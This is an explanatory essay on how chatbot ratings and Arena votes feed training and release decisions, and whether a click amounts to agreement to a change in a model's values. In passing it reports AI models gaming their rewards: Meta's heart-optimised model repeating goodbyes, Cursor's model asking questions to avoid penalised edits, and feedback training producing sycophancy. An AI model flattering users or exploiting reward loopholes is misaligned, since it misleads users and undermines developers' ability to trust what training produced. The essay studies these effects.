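# Momentary approval and reflective endorsement in chatbot ratings and arena votes

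## How clicks and votes are collected and how they change a model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Users can rate an answer by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, or ask for another answer to the same question. On a public voting site called Arena, they can choose between answers from two models whose names they do not know. Developers collect these signals, and some use them to train models or decide which version to release. Many small reactions can therefore change how a chatbot responds to everyone who uses it later.

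A tenant asks a chatbot for its opinion of her letter of complaint to her landlord. The chatbot calls the letter firm and fair, and she clicks the thumbs-up. Her click expresses *momentary approval*, which is a favourable reaction to an answer while or just after reading it. Suppose the landlord then takes offence, and a friend points out the paragraph that caused it. If she still thinks the chatbot gave her a good answer, her approval is now *reflective endorsement*, which is agreement with something after understanding it, considering it and, where relevant, seeing its results.

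Suppose the developer trains on thousands of clicks like hers, and the next version praises drafts more readily and points out fewer faults. That is a *value change*, a lasting shift in what a model tends to favour across many conversations. Here the shift is toward *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. *Authorization* is agreement that makes such a change legitimate, as distinct from a signal that merely causes it. The tenant's click helped to cause the change, but even her considered approval of the answer about her letter would not settle whether she, or anyone, agreed to it, because nobody asked her about the next version.

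### What the user sees and does

The thumb buttons appear under a finished answer. In Gemini, users click "Good response" or "Bad response" and may then select a reason or write a comment, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. From a click alone, the developer can't tell whether the user liked the facts, the tone or the length. In Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, users can press and hold an answer to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, reports that only about 0.1% of messages receive one.

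Regeneration is a user's request for a new answer to the same prompt. According to the documentation for Cloudscape, a design system for web interfaces, the regenerate button resubmits the same input, and the answer can differ because the model chooses its words partly by chance. Typing "try again" instead sends a new prompt, which the model interprets in context. Some menus also let the user choose how the new answer should differ. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* lists "Add Details" and "More Concise" beside "Try Again".

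Regenerating an answer does not by itself show that the user disliked the first one. The user may have wanted a second answer to choose from, or there may have been no first answer. In *Extend*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a ChatGPT user described regenerating after server errors and then being asked whether the new response was better or worse than one that had never appeared.

Arena collects votes in a more orderly way. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described the site in *Chatbot Arena*, which was also the site's original name (it later became LMArena, then Arena). A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting with both models until a winner emerges. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible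 do not count toward the official rankings, and the site draws a new pair of models after each vote.

Chiang and colleagues asked voters to compare answers rather than score them out of ten because a large crowd of strangers has no shared grading standard. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. The conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes followed a single question and a single pair of answers. Voters could check the facts or try out the advice before voting, but the votes do not record whether anyone did.

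Developers run similar comparisons inside their own products. In AI Studio, Google's tool for programmers, users sometimes see two responses to their prompt and pick one. Google's *Feedback* policy calls this "Inline Preference Voting" and covers storage of both responses and the user's choice.

### From votes to scores

Arena turns pairwise votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each chatbot one score, s, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

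P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

If A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 1.0, the difference is 0.5 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.61), or about 0.62, so A should win about 62 of 100 battles. Arena calculates the scores from the recorded wins and losses by finding the ones that make those results most probable. Arena also adds terms to the model to adjust for the length and formatting of answers, which is called style control.

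Adding ten points to every chatbot's score would not change the formula's predictions, so the scores have no fixed zero point. A high score therefore shows that voters preferred a chatbot to its rivals, but not that they found its answers good. The formula also gives two chatbots equal scores when half the voters strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

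### From scores to training

Training needs a score for every answer that a model might write, including answers no person has seen. Developers therefore build a *preference model* (many papers call it a reward model), which predicts which answer people would choose. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the standard version from Bradley–Terry, with individual answers in place of chatbots. The preference model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. For each pair in the data, training minimizes a penalty, −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer). The penalty is 0.47 if the chosen answer scores 0.5 above the rejected one, and 0.97 if it scores 0.5 below. Thousands of small adjustments to the model bring its scores into line with the recorded choices.

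The chatbot then goes through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model receives a prompt and writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights shape the result. Because the update changes the model's internal parameters, people's clicks also affect conversations unrelated to the ones they rated.

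How far a model should follow these preferences is a separate question. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating preference data as a set of correct answers. It describes them as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and notes that a labeler may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists, among the field's presumptions, the idea that pairwise preferences are a suitable basis for human values.

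In Meta's experiment with hearts, Han and colleagues took a million responses from live conversations and labelled each one individually, rather than in pairs. A response got a 1 if it had received a heart and a 0 if it had not, so the lack of a heart counted against it. They raised the share of hearts in the data to 10%, because hearts were too rare at their natural rate for a model to learn much from them. A model trained on these labels, called P[Love], predicted the chance that a response would receive a heart. They then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on three rewards at once: helpfulness and safety, both judged by paid annotators, and P[Love]. At each step the model wrote four candidate answers, and the selected one was used to update the model. The weight on P[Love] was zero in the baseline, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one.

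Real users then tried the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and by 28% with the aggressive one, though the larger gain was only from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to about 1,280. The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Answers from both optimized versions contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the aggressive version, which sometimes repeated its farewells turn after turn while the user was still typing.

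The model learned to say goodbye more often because people tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, a message with "bye" in it was twice as likely as the average message to get one. It is hard to believe that anyone who tapped a heart on a goodbye meant to ask for more goodbyes. Han and colleagues treat the pattern as *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. They also report that as hearts increased, the helpfulness measure fell by 16% in the aggressive version and 4% in the moderate one, which seems inconsistent with their summary claim that helpfulness was maintained.

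They argue for using such signals anyway because annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and their judgments may not match what ordinary users want, while users judge answers to questions they really had. But Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, writes that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. Both points can hold. The tenant knows better than any annotator what she wanted from her letter, but praise for it also flatters her.

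The programming tool Cursor converts user behaviour into rewards directly, without a preference model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that collects users' responses to the current model, adjusts the model, tests it and redeploys it, as often as every five hours. Part of the reward came from the edits the model made to users' code, and at one point the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues changed the reward. They argue that live users expose such loopholes faster than simulations do, and that a higher reward means a better model, provided the reward captures what users want.

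### Release tests and the leaderboard

Clicks can also change what people get without being used in training. In an A/B test, some users receive a changed model, and the developer compares their behaviour with that of other users. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its tests before a release look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, and that favourable signals from such a test had led it to launch an update it soon withdrew. According to *Grok 4.1* (2025), xAI moved preliminary builds of a new version of its chatbot Grok into live traffic for two weeks without announcement and ran blind comparisons there. Users preferred the new version to the old one 64.78% of the time.

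A test of this kind selects among existing models. Repeated over many updates, it pushes the model in a direction much as training does, because each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next. Han and colleagues propose predicting the test's result from a model's average P[Love] score on a fixed set of prompts. Across ten versions of Meta's model, this score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. The researchers recommend using it to help decide which versions to release, alongside checks on factuality and safety, and warn that used alone it would mainly reward a positive tone.

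They had picked hearts over thumbs partly because hearts correlated with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is some evidence that hearts reflect more than a passing mood, but people return to products for many reasons, and returning doesn't show that they thought an answer over.

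The Arena leaderboard operates outside the companies that develop the models. Developers submit unreleased models under codenames, and a model's score joins the public ranking if the developer releases it and it meets Arena's rules. In *How It Works*, Arena tells visitors that some of their feedback goes to model developers and directly influences how new models are "developed, refined, and released". Arena sells evaluations to those same developers, so it has reason to make the influence sound large. Still, developers have a real incentive to rank well. xAI tested Grok 4.1 on the site under the names "quasarflux" and "tensor", then advertised in its announcement that the model ranked first, 31 points ahead of the best model from any other company. If those points follow the usual Elo scale, on which 400 points mean odds of ten to one, the lead means winning about 54 battles in 100.

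### What developers disclose

Meta's paper and Cursor's post are unusually specific. OpenAI confirmed in May 2025 that it had used thumbs data as an additional reward in the update it withdrew. Three months later, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback", without explaining how, and was working to measure usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". xAI disclosed that it used AI models as judges to shape Grok 4.1's style and personality, but did not say whether it also trained on users' choices.

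Google says it uses feedback to improve its products and machine-learning technologies. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is slightly more specific. When a user clicks thumbs up or down, it keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and, according to its article *Is my data used for model training?*, may use it for research, studying user behaviour and training. The article does not specify whether a thumbs-up serves as a reward, a filter for examples or something for researchers to read.

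People can opt out of having their ChatGPT conversations used for training, but if they then rate an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around it, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Under these terms, the click counts as permission to use the conversation, but OpenAI does not ask the user what the training should make the model favour.

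## What a click would have to show to count as agreement to a value change

Under terms like OpenAI's, someone who rates an answer permits the company to use the conversation. A developer might want to claim more than this. Users know roughly where their ratings go, the argument would run, so by rating answers they agree to what the training does with them. For that to be right, a click would have to pass five tests:

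1. The judgment concerns the change in the model, and not just one answer.
2. The person knows what is at stake.
3. The judgment lasts.
4. The system under judgment did not produce it.
5. The people who click can speak for the people whom the change affects.

This set of five is new, but the arguments behind it come from philosophers who wrote about government, justice and addiction.

### Tacit consent

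In political philosophy, the closest idea to consent by clicking is *tacit consent*, which others infer from what a person does. John Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), held that only a person's own consent could place him under a government. If someone had never declared his consent, Locke inferred that he had agreed to obey a country's laws from the benefits he enjoyed there, such as owning land, lodging for a week or merely traveling on the highways.

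This consent lasts only as long as the enjoyment that gives rise to it, so a landowner who sells his land is free to join another commonwealth. A foreigner who lives quietly under a country's laws all his life never becomes a member of it, because Locke required an express promise for that. On this reasoning, a chatbot's user agrees to keep the rules of the service while she uses it. It is hard to extend that agreement to a change that outlasts her visit and affects people who have never heard of her, especially since Locke thought that a father could not bind even his own son by an agreement.

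David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that we can infer consent only where a person believes that the matter depends on his choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving his country, so staying there doesn't show that he consents to its government. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean.

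Most users can switch to a rival chatbot, so the ship is a poor comparison. They are closer to a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws, which Hume considered the truest case of tacit consent. But few users have that kind of knowledge. Someone who thinks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down goes to customer service has formed no view about the next version of the model. A visitor to Arena who has read there that votes influence how developers refine their models is better informed, though she still doesn't know how her vote will change them.

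### Liking an answer and wanting more like it

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting to do something from wanting to have a certain desire, which he called a *second-order desire*. He imagined several drug addicts with the same craving. One hates his addiction and struggles against it without success. Another has never asked himself whether he wants the craving. A third is delighted with it and would try to restore it if it faded. All of them take the drug, so an observer who recorded only that could not tell them apart.

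People who click thumbs-up on praise for a draft can differ in the same way. One may wish she were less easily pleased, another may never have thought about it, and a third might gladly use a chatbot that admired everything he wrote. The parallel is loose, because Frankfurt was writing about a person's own will, and a chatbot's tendencies are not part of its user's will. But in both cases, an attitude to a tendency is different from an attitude to one instance of it. A person may also have the opposite conflict, wanting a chatbot to be frank but disliking nearly every frank answer it gives him.

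Gary Watson, another philosopher, objected that a second-order desire is only one more desire, with no special authority. A person might not care which of her second-order desires wins. Watson appealed instead to people's values, the aims and principles they would defend when calm and not deceiving themselves. If he is right, a click counts as agreement only if the user has thought about the change and is judging it. Users asked "Do you want a more agreeable model?" would be judging the change, but they might answer carelessly.

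Watson also noticed that a desire can affect how someone evaluates its object, so that she judges it worthwhile only while she has the desire. Praise could plausibly affect a rating in the same way. While the tenant is pleased with her letter, the answer that praised it seems good to her.

### When a judgment is considered

The political philosopher John Rawls tried to specify which moral judgments deserve weight. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), he sets aside those that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the result. The rest are *considered judgments*, which come from people with the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. His earlier article, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), is stricter. It requires a careful inquiry into the facts, a fair chance for everyone concerned to state their side, and stability, meaning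 that competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.

Most people who click are able to judge well and want to. They are more likely to lack the opportunity, because they can click before acting on the answer.

The rule against personal gain is harder to apply to ratings. Rawls was looking for fair ways to settle conflicts of interest, where a judge with a stake in the case is a bad judge. The tenant's own interest is what matters in finding out whether she liked her answer, but when the question is whether a model with millions of users should give more praise, her stake in thinking well of her letter is a reason to discount her rating.

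Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed accounts of informed preference based on what a person would want with full knowledge of the relevant facts. Nobody has full knowledge, so a test that required it would rule out all consent. The rater needs to know only that ratings like hers will make the next version praise more, and roughly how many more faults it will fail to mention as a result.

Requiring a judgment to last doesn't rule out habits, which also last. Rawls's *reflective equilibrium* is the state a person reaches after weighing rival views and either revising her judgments or keeping them. This standard allows for changing one's mind for a good reason, but not for approval that collapses once the landlord's reply arrives. How often this collapse happens with chatbots is an empirical question. But Rawls doubted that anyone could examine every relevant argument, and he allowed that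 the course of the reflection might affect where it ends. Researchers can collect later or more deliberate judgments, but two reasonable methods might lead to opposite verdicts on the same change, and a developer could then choose the verdict it preferred.

The fourth test, on the influence of the system itself, is the hardest to defend. Its best support comes from Hume's example of a usurper who rules for ten or twelve years with troops so well disciplined that nobody even murmurs. Hume thought it would be absurd to infer that the people had consented. Flattery is milder than military force, but in both cases the party that benefits from the approval has helped to create it.

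In his 1951 article, by contrast, Rawls writes that the causes of a considered judgment, whether intuition, emotion or social conditioning, are irrelevant to his method. Yet he also excludes judgments that people make under threat of punishment or for profit, and those exclusions concern how the judgment came about.

Frankfurt's contented addict is a harder case. In Frankfurt's view, this man takes the drug freely because he wants the craving that moves him, and he may be fully responsible even if somebody else deliberately made him an addict. By the same reasoning, a user who has learned to love flattery from a flattering chatbot endorses it as genuinely as anyone could. One can accept this conclusion, but it has a serious drawback, because a developer could then obtain approval for almost any change by making it first and waiting for users to adapt. The test can't exclude all influence,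 since people learn what a chatbot is like by using it. It should exclude ratings that are high because of the feature in dispute, as when a chatbot's praise leads users to rate praise more highly.

Whether clicks count as agreement also depends on who is deciding for whom. Hume wrote that in England's Revolution a majority of seven hundred people determined the succession to the throne for nearly ten million. Even in democratic Athens, he believed, fewer than a tenth of those who had to obey the laws had voted for them. Hearts at Meta are also rare. A small group can speak for a large one if somebody chooses it to be representative, as pollsters try to do, but people who tap hearts select themselves. A value change also affects people who never open the chatbot, such as the landlord who receives the letter.

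### How training turns 55% into 88%

Even a perfectly representative set of votes can lead to a model that the voters would reject. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose a chatbot comments on drafts in two ways. Its agreeable answer praises the draft and touches lightly on the faults, while its blunt answer starts with the worst fault. At first it gives each of them half the time. Users then compare the two, and 55% of votes go to the agreeable one. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap g between the scores satisfies 0.55 = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), so

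g = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

If training maximized only this reward, the model would end up giving the agreeable answer every time, even if that answer scored only slightly higher. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They usually measure that movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. A number β sets the strength of the penalty.

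Let p be the share of agreeable answers after training. Only score differences matter, so the blunt answer can have a score of 0 and the agreeable one a score of g. Training then looks for the p that maximizes

J(p) = g·p − β × [p ln(p / 0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / 0.5)]

The first term is the average reward, and the bracket is the KL divergence from the 50/50 starting model. At the maximum, the slope of J is zero:

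g − β ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0

p / (1 − p) = exp(g / β)

With β = 0.1, the right-hand side is exp(2.0), or about 7.4, so the trained model gives about 88 agreeable answers in every 100. With β = 0.05, it is exp(4.0), or about 55, and the model gives about 98. Because exp(g) is 55/45, a penalty of 0.1 raises the voters' odds to the tenth power and a penalty of 0.05 raises them to the twentieth. A penalty of 1 would reproduce the 55/45 split, and any smaller penalty exaggerates it. If the developer trains at 0.1 and then trains the resulting model again on the same gap with the same penalty, the share of agreeable answers also reaches 98%.

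Would the voters want this model? Suppose each voter asks for comments on 20 drafts a month. She prefers the agreeable answer for 11 casual messages and the blunt one for the other nine, which are job applications and letters like the tenant's. If she votes sincerely every time, her votes split 55 to 45 in favor of the agreeable answer.

The original model gives her the kind of answer she wants 10 times in 20, on average. The trained model, with 88% agreeable answers, does so about 10.8 times, so by a simple count she is slightly better off. But if a missed fault in a job application matters three times as much to her as missing praise for a casual message, each unwanted blunt answer should count one point against a model and each unwanted agreeable answer three. The original model then gets 5.5 + 13.5 = 19 points a month, and the trained model gets about 1.3 + 23.8, or 25. She would reject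 the trained model even though she regrets none of her votes, and so would every other user like her.

Any factor above 11/9 (about 1.22) would give the same result as the factor of three, because the votes record how often she prefers each kind of answer, not how much it matters to her. The example assumes that the preference model can't distinguish important drafts from unimportant ones using the prompt. If it could, the trained chatbot might praise her casual messages and criticize her job applications, and she would probably be delighted. Real training also combines several rewards and may stop well before it reaches the maximum, so the calculation shows what can happen, not how far any particular model has moved.

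### Users in conflict with themselves

The user in this example knows what she wants. Many people are less consistent, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled mathematically what happens when a platform learns from such people's behaviour. They start with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want the host to refill the bowl, or may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, a refill would more likely be welcome.

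Their platform wants only to make its users happy, so greed plays no part in the problem. A user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Her impulsive self reacts first. With probability p an item hooks it, and she moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise her forward-looking self decides whether to stay. After each item, this self remains interested with probability q. While it is interested, an item gives it an average value of v, and every item costs it W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Once its interest ends, she still can't leave until an item fails to hook her impulsive self. On average, then, if she visits at all:

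length of session = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit to the forward-looking self = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she stays away altogether.

For illustration, let v be 2 and W be 1. With q = 0.8 and nothing to hook her impulsive self, the user looks at five items and gains 5. If the platform finds content that holds her interest longer, raising q to 0.9, she looks at ten items and gains 10. If it instead leaves q at 0.8 and makes the content more compulsive, with p = 5/6, she also looks at ten items but gains nothing. A platform that measures only session length records the same improvement in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only compulsiveness varies, sessions are longest exactly where the user's benefit falls to zero. If the content becomes any more compulsive than that, she quits.

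In this model, more compulsive content can increase the benefit if it is also more valuable. Suppose v rises by 0.8 times p. At p = 0.5, the session lasts six items and the benefit is 6, up from the original 5. A platform that keeps raising p to maximize session length ends at a p of about 0.9, where the session lasts 13.6 items and the benefit is zero.

Thumbs and votes differ from session lengths because clicking takes a small decision, which may well express the view of the forward-looking self. The model therefore doesn't prove that ratings mislead anyone, but it gives a reason to distrust a rising signal when there is nothing else to check it against. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even small amounts of additional data could help a platform work out which kind of content it has.

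### The case for clicks

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach known as *revealed preference*. This approach has considerable merit because choices have consequences for the person choosing, while people asked about their wishes may describe the person they would like to be. A user may say she wants a stern critic and then leave for a kinder chatbot. Her wish for a stern critic isn't necessarily the truer one. Watson pointed out that upbringing can leave people with scruples they don't endorse on reflection, and a belief that one ought to enjoy criticism could be one of these. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions do mean happier users if nothing hooks the impulsive self.

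Even if each vote perfectly reveals the user's preference, that preference is only between two answers. The user with 20 drafts a month chose correctly every time, but nobody offered her a choice between models. Better evidence would come from letting people use two versions for a month, telling them how the versions differ and then asking them to choose. xAI's blind comparison of two versions of Grok did a small part of this. Blinding protects the result from brand loyalty, but it also prevents users from knowing which change they are favouring.

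The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Adults are entitled to like warmth and reassurance. A developer that discounts their thumbs-ups because it thinks they don't really want what they click on substitutes its own judgment for theirs. Kleinberg and colleagues invite the same objection when they openly choose to treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's actual ones. A developer can also use a demand for reflection as an excuse to ignore anybody, by calling any inconvenient preference unreflective.

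But a developer can decline to treat a click as agreement to a value change without overriding the click. The tenant can still have her praise, and the developer could give her a setting that provides more of it. She never asked for a say over everyone else's chatbot, and she does not get one. Training on the majority's votes would override the 45% who chose the blunt answer. The charge does hold when users understand a change, have thought it over and still want it, but the developer refuses for their own good.

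Defenders of clicks can also point out, correctly, that nobody agreed to the original model either, which limits what the five tests can establish. Hume called the people's consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but he thought it so rare that governments must have some other foundation as well. A developer may likewise have good reasons for a change other than anyone's agreement, such as greater accuracy. It should then defend the change on those grounds rather than cite clicks.

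It seems excessive to demand more of a click that helps adjust a chatbot than of a vote that helps install a government. Voters don't have to prove that they have read the manifestos. Some vote on impulse, others regret their vote within a month, and campaigns work hard to produce the opinions that ballots then record, but we still accept the result.

A sound procedure can give authority to a result even if many participants were careless, which is a good argument against applying the tests of knowledge and duration to each person separately. Elections have such a procedure: the ballot names the candidates, citizens know that they are choosing a government, each has one vote, and the losers can try again on a known date. Amplification is no objection in itself, since a candidate with 55% of the vote takes the whole office, and voters know that rule beforehand. Ratings inside a chatbot have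 almost none of these features. One person can click a hundred times and another never, and the developer can weight the clicks as it likes without announcing what they will decide.

Arena comes closer, because its visitors know that they are voting and can see the resulting ranking. But they are only choosing the better of two answers. Their votes don't show agreement to a value change, just as enjoying one speech more than another doesn't show support for the policies in it.

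## What the records of arena votes show

Arena's visitors know they are voting, but they don't give their reasons. The site has released large samples of votes with the prompts and answers, and researchers have searched these samples for features that winning answers share. They have studied length the most.

### How style control works

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on the site, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, suspected that voters were rewarding long, neatly formatted answers. In August it introduced style control to adjust for this. Its post *Does style matter?* describes the method.

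LMSYS counts four things in every answer: tokens (words or pieces of words), headers, lists and bold passages. For each battle, it then calculates the relative difference between the two answers. For length, this is

(length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

On this measure, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by about 0.02, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, although both gaps are 20 tokens. LMSYS then "normalizes" the differences. The post doesn't define the word, but it usually means rescaling the differences so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how much they typically vary. If the standard deviation for length were 0.25, one unit would separate an answer of 500 tokens from one of 300.

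The four rescaled differences, z₁ to z₄, go into the Bradley–Terry formula beside the chatbots' scores, each with its own weight γ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

LMSYS estimates the scores and the weights from the same votes, which is possible because a chatbot's answers vary in length. The weight on length goes up if the longer answer tends to win whichever chatbot wrote it, but if one chatbot wins just as often with its short answers as with its long ones, its score goes up instead.

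The weight for length was 0.249, far above those for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If two chatbots have equal scores and their answers differ only in length, by one standard deviation, the longer answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.249)), or about 0.56.

Winning 56 battles in 100 is often a bigger margin than the one between leading chatbots. It equals about 43 points on the usual Elo scale, more than the 31-point lead that xAI advertised for Grok 4.1. Style control can therefore change a comparison considerably. If a chatbot beats a rival 60% of the time with answers that are always one standard deviation longer, its advantage is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Subtracting 0.25 for length leaves 0.16, so its predicted win rate at equal length is 54%.

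These were some of the changes in the overall ranking, where chatbots can tie:

| Chatbot | Rank before style control | Rank after style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its own figures show no change overall and a rise from fourth to third on hard prompts.

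Arena still adjusts its rankings with regression terms of this kind. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 the site set its ranking of chatbots with web search to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, because style had different effects there. This implies style control was the default elsewhere. In May 2026 Arena added two terms for votes collected during ordinary chats. One corrects for a tendency to choose the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a chatbot has when a model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

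Hardly anyone would defend preferring an answer because it is on the left, so removing the effect of position from the votes is easy to justify, but removing the effect of length is harder to justify.

### Does a longer answer tell the voter more?

Voters may prefer a longer answer because it contains more of what they need, or because it looks as though more work went into it. The votes would produce the same weight of 0.249 in either case. If voters want the extra content, style control penalizes chatbots for being helpful, but if they are responding to the appearance of effort, a ranking without style control rewards padding.

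LMSYS acknowledges that showing the reasoning behind an answer can make the answer both longer and better, and it planned randomized trials to separate the two effects. A trial that gave some voters a long version of an answer and others a short one would help show whether length itself wins votes. To find out whether the longer version served voters better, researchers would also need to do something like test what the voters had learned.

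Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to break the preference for length into parts, though their judge was an AI model. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer depends on the sum of its desirability and its information mass. *Desirability* is the probability that the judge accepts the answer, regardless of its length, and it reflects qualities such as correctness and consistency. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is, given the question.

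Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 805 instructions in several ways, then had GPT-4 compare these answers with its ordinary ones. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But answers pasted three times won less than half the time, and answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, so GPT-4 was not rewarding length alone. Asking GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70%, so a large gain in win rate doesn't require a better model.

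It is uncertain how far this applies to people. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a very long answer, while people preferred a shorter one. Entropy is also a poor measure of usefulness. A paragraph on the history of tenancy law would add information to the chatbot's comments on the tenant's letter but wouldn't help her get her repairs done.

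### Refusals, formatting and tone

Style control adjusts only for features that someone thought to count. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a method that finds features automatically. They represented each answer as a list of numbers that captures much of its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe these differences with 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair. They used a language model to put each feature into words and a regression to estimate how each feature was related to the votes when length was held constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding.

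The strongest preference in the Arena data was against refusals, which had a win rate 31 percentage points lower. Answers that avoided sexual or intimate roleplay had a win rate 14 points lower. Answers formatted with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 points higher.

Movva and colleagues report that votes against refusals often favored toxic content. People also have good reason to vote against a chatbot that refuses a harmless request, and the 31-point figure covers both kinds of refusal. By contrast, the annotators behind HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, marked answers down by 14 points for complying with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing.

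A voter who got help with a violent request might still stand by his vote a year later, but the people put at risk would have had no say in it. Movva and colleagues found that reversing the labels on harmful examples improved safety by 37% on RewardBench 2, a test for preference models, with no loss in general performance. A developer may well be right to reverse these labels, even though doing so overrules the voters.

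The 19 points for formatting seem to conflict with LMSYS's small weights for headers, lists and bold text. One likely reason is that LMSYS's regression includes a score for each chatbot, while Movva and colleagues hold only length constant. If better chatbots also format their answers more heavily, part of their advantage will look like a preference for formatting. The figure for refusals could be similarly distorted if weaker chatbots refuse more often.

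Movva and colleagues say they can't tell whether these features caused the votes, but that a model can learn a feature from the data even if that feature didn't cause them. Training on votes can therefore strengthen a tendency that no voter had in mind, much as training on hearts made Meta's model say goodbye more often.

In a post on a personal blog, Andy Liu (2026) tried to separate style from quality by looking at evenly matched chatbots. Liu used 140,000 text conversations released by Arena and predicted winners from eleven features, including word count, formatting and a flattery score, without using the meaning of the answers. Given a random win and a random loss, this method ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 58.5% in battles between chatbots whose overall win rates were within five points of each other. Using only the chatbots'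 overall win rates gave 53%.

Style therefore seems to predict votes even when the chatbots are about equally strong. A figure of 58.5% is too low to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner in close matches. Two chatbots with similar averages can also give answers of very different quality to a particular question, and the better answer may happen to be better organized.

The flattery score did not predict wins. This is some evidence that Arena doesn't reward sycophancy, but a simple text score could easily miss a chatbot that accepts a user's mistaken view without praising her. Most votes also follow a single question, which gives a chatbot fewer chances to flatter the user than a long conversation would. Movva and colleagues also examined another dataset, Community Alignment. There, answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism, much as the tenant's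 chatbot did with her letter, had a win rate 12 points higher.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to style control, using an AI model to sort answers into five tones. In raw win rates, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. The effects of tone were small in the regression, which also accounts for length, formatting and each chatbot's score. The largest weight for any tone was −0.043, for a negative tone, compared with 0.238 for length, and the weight for emojis was close to zero. Still, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking after the adjustment, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

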